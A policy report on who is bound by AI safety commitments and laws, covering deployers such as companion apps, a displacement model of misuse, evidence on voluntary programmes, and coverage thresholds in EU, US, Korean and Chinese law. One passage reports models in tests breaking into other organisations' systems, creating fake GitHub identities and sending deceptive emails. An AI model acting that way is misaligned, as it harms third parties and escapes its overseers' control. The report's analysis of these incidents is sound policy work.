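A company with millions of existing customers can give a chatbot a large audience quickly. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, said in February 2024 that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The figure is old, and one customer may have had several conversations.

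The clearest ruling on responsibility for such chatbots came from a small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

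Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a modern language model, since the conversation took place in November 2022. But the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology. It found Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The ruling concerned one fare and does not bind courts elsewhere, but it is a finding against a deployer, which the Character.AI cases have not yet produced.

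A hospital that offers patients a chatbot makes similar decisions with higher stakes. It decides whether the chatbot handles only appointments or also discusses symptoms, and how quickly a nurse sees a worrying message. The model's supplier may not know how many nurses are on duty.

### How a supplier's promises reach a deployer

The safety commitments a supplier signs do not bind its customers, but some of the supplier's safeguards still protect a deployer's users because those safeguards are built into the model or the service that runs it. Suppliers pass on other obligations by contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google require business customers to accept usage policies that prohibit certain uses, and can suspend customers who break them. Deployers usually include similar prohibitions in their own terms for users.

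The person with the least control may end up with most of the responsibility. Kindroid, a companion app in the April survey, told the project that its users "bear sole responsibility for the content they seek to generate". Prohibiting content also does little if nobody checks whether users comply. The terms of the video app DreamFace prohibited sexually explicit content, but in January the app made a topless video on request.

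Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, the report on the April survey, also describes a case where a supplier's safeguards were missing from a deployer's product. xAI's own Grok app blocked attempts to undress women in uploaded photos, but another app, Uncensored AI, produced a topless image on request after telling users that xAI might process their pictures. Its developer in Tokyo, Masaki Matsushita, said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce such content. He tightened the moderation settings and continued to use Grok.

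xAI therefore seems to have applied stricter filters in its own app than in the service it sold, or to have let customers loosen them. It had signed the Seoul commitments, but these concern severe risks from frontier models, not fake nudes. The report gives no sign that xAI had noticed the problem before the researchers did, and xAI did not answer their questions.

Even an attentive supplier often lacks the context to judge a request. "How can I lose five kilos by June?" is an ordinary question from an adult in a fitness app, but a worrying one from a thirteen-year-old who has told a companion character that she has stopped eating. The supplier may receive the same sentence in both cases. Only the app has the user's declared age, and the supplier sees the earlier chat only if the app sends it.

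A supplier that notices a problem can threaten to cut the deployer off. The threat is weaker when a product is built on several suppliers' models, because the deployer can send its requests to another one. Character.AI replaced its own models with other developers' models and kept its characters and users, so even a very large companion app can survive a change of model. A supplier that enforces its policy may therefore just lose the customer to a less strict competitor.

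A deployer of an open-weight model may have no continuing contract with its developer, and neither DeepSeek nor Meta can monitor copies that Character.AI runs itself. The deployer can also retrain the model, as Perplexity did in February 2025 to make DeepSeek's R1 answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. Many people would consider that an improvement, but a deployer with different aims could remove refusals that protect users.

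### Do deployers need a seat of their own?

Officials might reasonably leave deployers out of a negotiation if their suppliers' signatures already protected the public. That argument depends on four premises:

1. The supplier has signed a commitment that covers the model.
2. The commitment covers the harm in question.
3. The supplier's safeguards still work inside the deployer's product.
4. The supplier can notice misuse and stop it.

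Someone might ask a coding product that runs a frontier model on Anthropic's computers for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic has signed commitments that cover that risk. The model's refusal training also works in the coding product, and Anthropic can screen the requests itself. A separate promise from the product's maker would add fairly little, although the maker could help identify the user, since Anthropic may see only the maker's account.

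The premises fail more often with companion apps. The first, that the supplier has signed a government text, is false for any Character.AI character that runs on DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek has signed none of the texts compared earlier. Meta has signed most of them but cannot see what Character.AI's users write. Neither supplier decides whether a character may present itself as a therapist, and no text that a supplier has signed clearly covers emotional dependence.

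Officials could ask model suppliers to promise more. A supplier might agree to require age checks on every companion app it serves, audit the largest apps, and share the names of banned customers to keep them from moving to a competitor. This could work for closed models, but it would make a few AI companies responsible for supervising thousands of other businesses and give some deployers another reason to switch to open-weight models.

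There are far too many deployers to include them all in negotiations over safety commitments. A developer who ignores emails from researchers is unlikely to sign a commitment, and may not have the staff to carry one out. Duties on app stores are probably a better way to reach such developers. Negotiation makes more sense for large companies that run their own products, such as Snap or the new owner of Character.AI. Some deployers have already signed the EU's code on AI-generated content, though it covers a much narrower subject.

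The attorneys general in the Character.AI case have in effect written a first draft of safety commitments for deployers. They want a buyer to check users' ages with more than a self-declared birthday, restrict minors' open-ended chats, and remove characters that claim to be doctors, therapists or lawyers. They also want safeguards for users in crisis and limits on training models with people's chats. Most of these conditions apply to the product rather than the underlying models, so DeepSeek and Meta could not meet them for Character.AI.

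## How much protection is lost when actors are absent

A safety commitment from DeepSeek or the new owner of Character.AI would benefit the public only if it led the company to do something it would not have done anyway. The record of earlier signatories gives some idea of how likely that is.

### What the White House signatories disclosed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and gave a point only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

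The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the gap arose because the promises suited the first group's businesses better.

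Some scores seem to depend on what a company makes. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, including some that hardly develop models. Fourteen got a full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Only the lower average is possible if eleven companies scored zero and none got a full score.

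These scores measure how much companies disclosed, not how safe they are. Most of the promises did not require companies to publish what they had done, and companies have good reason not to describe how they catch spies among their staff. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

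The study also has no comparison group. If DeepSeek had scored 50% on the same indicators, signing would seem to make almost no difference. A score of 10% would make signing look more useful, although companies that sign may already differ from those that don't.

### What the Seoul signatories published

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because every signatory promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Twelve of the twenty had done so by that December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

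Five of the six companies without a framework publish open-weight models. They resemble DeepSeek and Moonshot more than OpenAI does, so their record is probably a better guide to what a signature from DeepSeek would achieve. Five companies is a small sample, and they may lack a framework for other reasons, such as a small staff or a home government that prefers its own process. Still, this evidence gives little reason to expect a signature alone to achieve much.

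Even the published frameworks often lack the thresholds or stopping rules that the companies promised at Seoul. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These counts may have changed since, because companies revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by November.

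In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, which they say may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious criticism is that the wording is often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it did what it had committed to.

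### What happened in the chemical industry

Unlike the AI studies, research on an older voluntary programme has a comparison group. The main trade association of American chemical companies created the programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt over 100 management practices. But members chose their own pollution targets and graded their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

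In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 factories and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business.

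The dirtier firms in each line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method depends on the few firms that joined or left during the study. They therefore warn against concluding that the programme made members worse, though they are more confident that it did not improve them.

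Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise that study for not properly accounting for firms' choice of whether to join. If firms with stubborn pollution problems joined to get help, for example, a useful programme could appear to have no effect. They tried to separate the programme's effect from the reasons for joining using facts about a firm's other factories. Strict air-pollution rules at a firm's New Jersey factory might make membership cheaper for the whole firm, but should not directly change emissions at its Louisiana factory.

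Using data on 2,735 factories up to 2001, they also found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to output (estimated from employee numbers). In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher than it would otherwise have been, which is about as much as the industry normally improves in a year. Their method assumes that a cleaner process at one factory doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up another, which may not always hold. But two teams used different methods, and neither found a benefit.

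King and Lenox found that firms outside Responsible Care improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. One possible reason is that the programme drew attention to the firms that had not joined. A published list of AI signatories might put similar pressure on absent companies, but chemical firms had to report their emissions, and nobody publishes comparable figures for the harm done with each AI model.

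The American nuclear industry had a more successful programme. King and Lenox cite research crediting its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members and the backing of a government regulator. Twice, the institute gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

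The White House accord of 2026 at least calls for an external auditor, which Responsible Care did not require until 2002. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified or what counts as independent. A firm could therefore help design a company's safety controls and then audit them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but her description of the gap is accurate.

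### A simple model of misuse

Suppose the commitments do work, and every signatory has good safeguards. A person whom one service refuses can still try another. Three quantities determine how much misuse the safeguards prevent:

- *c* is the share of attempts that people make through covered services, meaning those whose safeguards a commitment guarantees.
- *e* is the share of those attempts that the safeguards block.
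- *d* is the share of blocked users who then succeed elsewhere. This is displacement.

If every attempt through an uncovered service succeeds, the share of all attempts prevented is *c* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

In this example, 1,000 people each try to get an AI model to help with a scam. If *c* is 0.8, 800 of them use a covered service, and if *e* is 0.9, the safeguards block 720 of those. If half of the 720 succeed elsewhere, the safeguards have stopped 360 of the 1,000 people, or 36%. The table uses the same *c* with different values of *d*. All the numbers are illustrative.

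| Share of blocked users who succeed elsewhere (*d*) | Attempts prevented if safeguards block 90% | Attempts prevented if safeguards block 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 7.2% | 8% |

When *d* is 0.9, making the safeguards perfect stops only eight more people in 1,000. Reducing *d* from 0.9 to 0.8 instead would stop 72 more. If displacement is that high, signatories could spend a great deal on better filters and prevent hardly any more scams.

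Adding a signatory may also achieve very little if it only raises *c*. With *d* still at 0.9, raising *c* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the share prevented from 7.2% to 8.1%. But if most blocked users had been going to the new signatory, *d* would fall too. If *d* fell to 0.5, the share prevented would rise to 40.5%. So officials who want to reduce misuse should focus less on an absent company's size than on whether blocked users turn to it.

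### What happens after a refusal

Measuring *d* is hard because a company can see its own refusals but not what users do next on other services. The cases described earlier give only indirect evidence.

When Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, users moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. That share, about 0.1, may understate *d* because it counts models rather than users. If the 5,000 were the most popular models, most users may have found what they wanted, and some people will already have had copies.

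During the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model after a commercial model's safeguards had blocked its work. This is a clearer case of displacement, though not of misuse. For skilled people with an urgent reason to continue, *d* may be close to 1. If an app refuses a teenager's request for a fake nude of a classmate, the teenager may give up or may find another app in the same store within minutes.

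An average can hide this difference. Suppose that 90% of the 720 blocked users are casual and that only 10% of them succeed elsewhere, compared with 95% of the remaining, determined users. Safeguards would then have stopped about 583 casual users but only four of the 72 determined ones, preventing 59% of all attempts. That would be a good result if the harm were fake nudes, where casual users probably do much of the damage. If the harm were a biological attack, stopping the four determined users would matter more than stopping the 583 casual ones.

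Displacement also depends on what the person wants the model to do. Almost any model can write a scam email, so a refusal from the best one achieves little. A refusal achieves more when only the newest closed models can do the task, until an open model catches up. If that takes four months, *d* might be 0 for those months and 0.9 for the rest of the year. With attempts spread evenly and the other numbers unchanged, the safeguards would prevent about 29% of the year's attempts, about five-sixths of them in the first four months. This delay is most valuable if others use it, for instance to fix the software flaws that the new models can find.

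The model underestimates the protection on uncovered services. In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified open-weight models complied at least partly with only 19.2% of unsafe requests, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have made their own safety promises in China. If half of the attempts that start on uncovered services fail permanently, that prevents another 10% of all attempts. But modified models complied far more often, so a determined user who looks for one will often succeed.

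The value of *c* may be too optimistic. Closed models account for about 80% of ordinary use, according to research cited earlier, but people planning a crime have a reason to avoid services that keep logs. If only 40% of them start with a covered service, the figure for *d* = 0.5 falls from 36% to 18%.

The formula also overstates the effect of signing, because many companies would have safeguards anyway to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. If a company would have blocked 70% of attempts without signing and blocks 90% after signing, signing adds only 20 percentage points. With *c* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.5, that is 8% of all attempts, rather than the 36% the formula gives.

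Blocking an attempt can be useful even if the user succeeds elsewhere. A covered service can ban the account, warn other companies or report a serious threat to the police. People who expect this may never try, and the model leaves them out.

### The case for a small circle

Some dangers do not depend on users. For example, a company may lose control of a powerful model during training or testing, before anyone outside can use it. Only a few companies develop such models, so a commitment among them could cover most of this risk.

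In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. No hobbyist or app maker could have prevented the Meta incident. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because Irregular, an outside testing company, had set up the test wrongly. The model then exploited a flaw in another firm's service and made unauthorised changes.

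Nolan also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models against real people and organisations during its tests, including creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards, so the number is weak evidence of how the released products behave. But this accident happened at a government tester, and Meta's involved a contractor, so a small circle for this kind of risk should include testing organisations as well as developers.

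An absent company matters less for accidents than in the misuse model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is about 11.4%. A commitment that halves the risk at all six lowers this to 5.9%. If one developer refuses and the risk is halved at only five, the chance is 6.8%, about one percentage point higher. The difference is small because an accident prevented at one developer does not move to another. Misusers can switch services, so one popular uncovered service can undo most of the protection the others provide.

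The calculation assumes that the sixth company is no more careless than the others and doesn't speed up when they slow down. If signatories delay a risky training run, an absent competitor may carry it out first. So the group has to include every developer that could soon build a comparable model. Chinese developers are only months behind by most estimates, so a group of six American companies is probably too narrow even to protect against accidents.

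Cooperation is also easier to sustain in a small group. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups need penalties because each member is tempted to let the others do the work. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the result to do more than their share. A company may also share details of a dangerous flaw with five others but not with forty.

Companies that haven't signed the commitments can still benefit from them. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Jennifer Nash notes that firms enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association without joining. Similarly, if the six signatories prevent a disaster that would have turned the public against AI, a start-up that didn't sign also keeps its customers.

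### Who can afford the rules

Smaller companies also complain that the members of a small group may write rules that only they can afford to follow. The smaller labs' complaints about the August framework reflect a similar concern, and Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the process a "de facto licensing regime".

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, makes a similar argument about the September accord. It says the accord's four layers match what the signatories already have, and that what they value most is the line about turning those layers into law. Open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would then have to build the same structure from nothing. The newsletter adds that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the big labs' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

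A fixed cost is a greater burden for a small firm. If an internal team and an outside auditor cost $2 million a year, they take a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $8 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion. Desai warns that the system will have gaps if audits are too expensive for smaller firms.

But AI Central probably exaggerates how ready the signatories were. Officials gave them until the end of 2026 to form their internal teams and hire auditors, which suggests that some did not yet meet all of the accord's terms. AI Central also says that these terms are weaker than what any of the signatories had publicly demanded, so the signatories probably did not intend the accord to burden competitors, unless they expect a much stricter law later.

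For now, a company outside the accord and the August framework has fewer obligations. The hypothetical start-up behind Linnet doesn't have to pay an auditor, form a board committee, or wait up to 30 days for a government review before releasing a model. This gives it an advantage over a competing signatory that does all three.

The exemption would be worth less if big customers started to insist on models that the government has reviewed. A bank might do so because its choice of model would be easier to defend if something went wrong. Nolan's sources worry that this could happen, but they don't describe having already lost customers over it. Their worry is reasonable while the framework stays secret.

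Officials could exempt a small developer from the cost and still include it in the discussion. They could publish the framework, invite comments from companies it doesn't cover, and let a small lab volunteer a model for review. If Congress later turned the accord into law, it could match the duties to a model's dangers, so that Linnet's makers would not need a board committee to release a model well behind the frontier.

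## Laws that apply without a signature

A statute binds DeepSeek, the buyer of Character.AI or a volunteer on Hugging Face whether or not they agree to it. Legislators have to describe whom a law covers, because a list of names would be out of date within months. Most AI laws use one or more of four tests: how much computing power went into a model, how much money its developer earns, how many people use it, or what a company does with it.

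### What each test catches

A compute test counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six. If Linnet's makers trained its 30 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens, they used about 5 × 10^24 operations. Developers can calculate this number before release, and a larger number usually means a more capable model.

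The test misses developers who get good results with relatively little compute. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, its main model of late 2024, lists 37 billion active parameters (those used for any single token) and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for the most advanced models and a thirtieth of California's.

A law that applies only above a revenue threshold exempts firms that cannot afford lawyers and auditors, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and has nothing to sell yet. A threshold based on the number of users tracks public exposure more closely, but an open-weight developer can't count the people who run downloaded copies.

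A role test covers anyone who offers a certain kind of product, often regardless of the provider's size. Coverage therefore depends on how the law defines the product. For example, a law on companion chatbots may not cover a homework assistant that a lonely teenager treats as a romantic partner.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Coverage under the EU's AI Act depends on compute, reach and role. European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the test was indicative, so a model above the threshold is not automatically covered. Linnet is almost certainly covered because its training took 50 times the threshold.

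The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, gives the provider of such a model four main duties:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators who ask for it;
- tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

A higher threshold applies to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. Providers of these models must also test them against attack, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft or tampering. The Commission can change the thresholds as training methods improve.

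The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of business and end users, according to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This could cover a popular model that falls below the compute threshold. But people who download open weights usually don't register with the developer, so the presumption applies much more readily to a closed service than to Linnet.

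### What open release exempts a developer from

A developer can skip the first two of the four duties if it releases the model under a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute it, and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, even if they have an open licence.

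The exemption leaves deployers with more testing to do. The company behind the companion app needs to know what the model does badly, but an exempt developer does not have to document this for it. The published information on usage may help.

Foreign open-source developers get another exemption. A provider from outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative there before it offers a general-purpose model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Regulators can deal with the representative in place of the developer. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. An open-source developer below the systemic-risk level needs no representative, so regulators may have nobody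 in the EU to contact.

A foreign developer might try to avoid the Act by forbidding use of its model in the EU. If it does, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. That company could then have to summarise training data it has never seen.

### Modifiers and the one-third test

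Anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the threshold is indicative, and that the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

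For Linnet, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. A modifier who doesn't know how much computing power the developer used can instead compare the computing power used for the modification with a third of 10^23 operations (about 3.3 × 10^22), or with a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. Hardly any volunteer will reach even the lowest of these figures.

The high threshold protects the many European businesses that adapt a model to their own documents or language, which is the reason the Commission's spokesperson gave for it. But computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. A volunteer can remove a model's refusals for less than the price of a new phone, while a company might spend a thousand times as much just to improve the model's Portuguese.

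Volunteers may also fall outside the Act because, under its definition, a model or system reaches the EU market only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. A hobbyist who uploads files for fun can argue that this is not a commercial activity.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

The Act separates models from the systems that people build with them. A company that sells a companion app under its own name is the provider of an AI system, though this report calls it a deployer. Since August 2, 2026, its chatbot has had to tell users that they are talking to a machine. The model's developer remains responsible for documenting the model.

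Much heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a company can take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider:

1. It puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

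An employer that turned a general chatbot into a job interviewer would fall into the last category. The original provider would then have to hand over documentation, explain known weaknesses and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

When a company builds an open-weight general-purpose model into a high-risk system, the Act requires the company and the model's developer to agree in writing on what information and help the developer will provide. Most open-source suppliers are exempt, but those that supply general-purpose models are not. Linnet's developers may never have heard of the company asking for an agreement.

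Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed most of the act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and those for AI systems inside regulated products to August 2, 2028.

### The ban on fake intimate images

Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban has no compute, revenue or user threshold, so it applies to a solo developer of a photo app just as it does to xAI.

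Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it intends the system to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A "tap to view" button that removes a blur would be hard to defend.

Safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". A developer that trains an open image model to refuse is therefore probably not in breach if a volunteer later retrains it to comply. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but which measures are reasonable depends on how it released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example.

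The ban also applies to deployers, but only when they use a system to make the material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is subject to criminal law or school discipline instead.

### First use of the Commission's powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, restrict a model's availability in the EU and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

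Within a month the AI Office sent its first requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets. One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

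Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24 as the date. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he may have seen the letters. He says the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether they are covered, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or complied with its chapters another way.

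Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (October 2026) reports that some of the Commission's requests went to Chinese companies. It links the 30 companies to questions about safety instead of copyright, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate on that point. No major Chinese developer had signed the code by September, so the Chinese recipients are the clearest known case of the Commission using its powers on companies that have not signed it. The Commission has not named them, and Arab48 notes that a request does not establish a breach.

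A letter is a modest start, but voluntary processes have no equivalent. The White House could not make Alibaba answer a question about its training data. If a model provider's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Companies that build on a model can help by reporting its provider through a channel that the European Commission opened on July 31 (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

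*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the code, about their safety incidents. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI says regulators should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That makes sense for a small office, but it would mean using the new powers mainly on companies that already take part in the negotiations.

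### State laws in the United States

The frontier AI laws in California and New York have much higher compute thresholds than the EU's rules. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Developers of these models must publish a report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

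New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, used training cost to determine which developers it covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Neither law exempts open weights, but most open-weight developers fall below the compute threshold and so are not covered. The revenue test exempts developers from only some duties. A Chinese laboratory that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $300 million would have to report incidents to California, but it would not have to publish a framework, as OpenAI must.

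SB 53 also counts the operations in any fine-tuning that a developer applies to an earlier model. It is unclear whether a person who fine-tunes somebody else's very large model must also count the operations in its original training. If so, a hobbyist with one graphics card could legally be a frontier developer. Courts would probably resist that reading, but a short amendment could rule it out.

California's product laws also cover deployers. SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state, regardless of the company's size or where the model came from. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a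 violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Like Character.AI's own limit on teenagers, this rule misses children who give a false age, and an operator that asks fewer questions knows less.

SB 942 covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than one million monthly visitors or users and that people in California can access. It requires these providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems make, though not in text, and to offer a free tool for detecting the marks.

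A provider that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer has removed it. This works for a company that rents out a closed model, but an open-weight developer can revoke only the legal permission, because the customer still has a copy of the model. California has also placed duties on large platforms and on sites that host models.

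### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, combines several tests. Its strictest safety duties start at 10^26 operations. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three conditions in the government's decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
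- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million);
- at least one million daily users in South Korea on average over the last three months of the previous year.

That a company needs to meet only one of the tests matters more than the exact thresholds. A popular free chatbot can meet the user test with no revenue, and a specialised business service can meet the revenue test with few users. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines in the first year. A large company will appoint a representative because it wants to stay in the market, but the fine gives a company with no such plans little reason to do so.

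China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. Whether they apply to a company depends mainly on what it does. They cover companies that offer the public in mainland China a service that imitates a human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The December 2025 draft also required a security assessment once a service had one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Both thresholds are far below the size of the largest companion apps, so the requirement would have applied to a mid-sized start-up as well as to ByteDance.

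### Three actors under the same laws

Actor A trains an open-weight text model with 5 × 10^24 operations. It has 30 million monthly users and $100 million in annual revenue. Actor B runs a companion app on A's model and has 20 million users. Actor C, a volunteer, fine-tunes A's model with 10^21 operations and publishes the result, which people download a million times.

The table rests on some further assumptions. A gives the weights away under a free licence and makes money by selling AI services, including a general chatbot. B's app produces only text. C uploads files and sells nothing. A and B have users in every place listed, but none of the three has an office in the EU or South Korea.

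| Law | Actor A: developer | Actor B: companion app | Actor C: volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes, but only the copyright policy and training summary | No, unless A excludes use in the EU | No, far below the one-third mark |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Only if the Commission designates the model | No | No |
| EU representative for a foreign model provider | No, while the open-source exemption holds | No | No |
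| EU duty to identify chatbots | Yes, for its own chatbot | Yes | No |
| EU high-risk duties (from December 2027) | No | Only if it offers the app for a high-risk purpose | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No, a twentieth of the compute mark | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Only if its chatbot meets the definition of a companion | Yes | No, C runs no chatbot |
| California SB 942 | Large enough, but text needs no mark | Large enough, but text needs no mark | No |
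| South Korean domestic representative | Yes, through its AI revenue | Yes, if it meets the revenue or user test | No |
| Chinese rules on human-like services | Only if its chatbot offers emotional interaction | Yes | No |

B has the most duties, which seems right because it controls most of what its users experience. But these laws concern B's product and do not require anyone to test the underlying model for dangerous abilities. A has to summarise its training data for the EU but does not have to show that the model is safe. C has no duties under any law in the table, even if the fine-tuning removed every refusal.

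If A continues training the same model for slightly more than another 5 × 10^24 operations, the total passes 10^25, and A loses the open-source exemption, must appoint an EU representative, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could produce the same result by designating the existing model. A's 30 million monthly users make designation plausible, although the Commission would also have to consider the model's capabilities.

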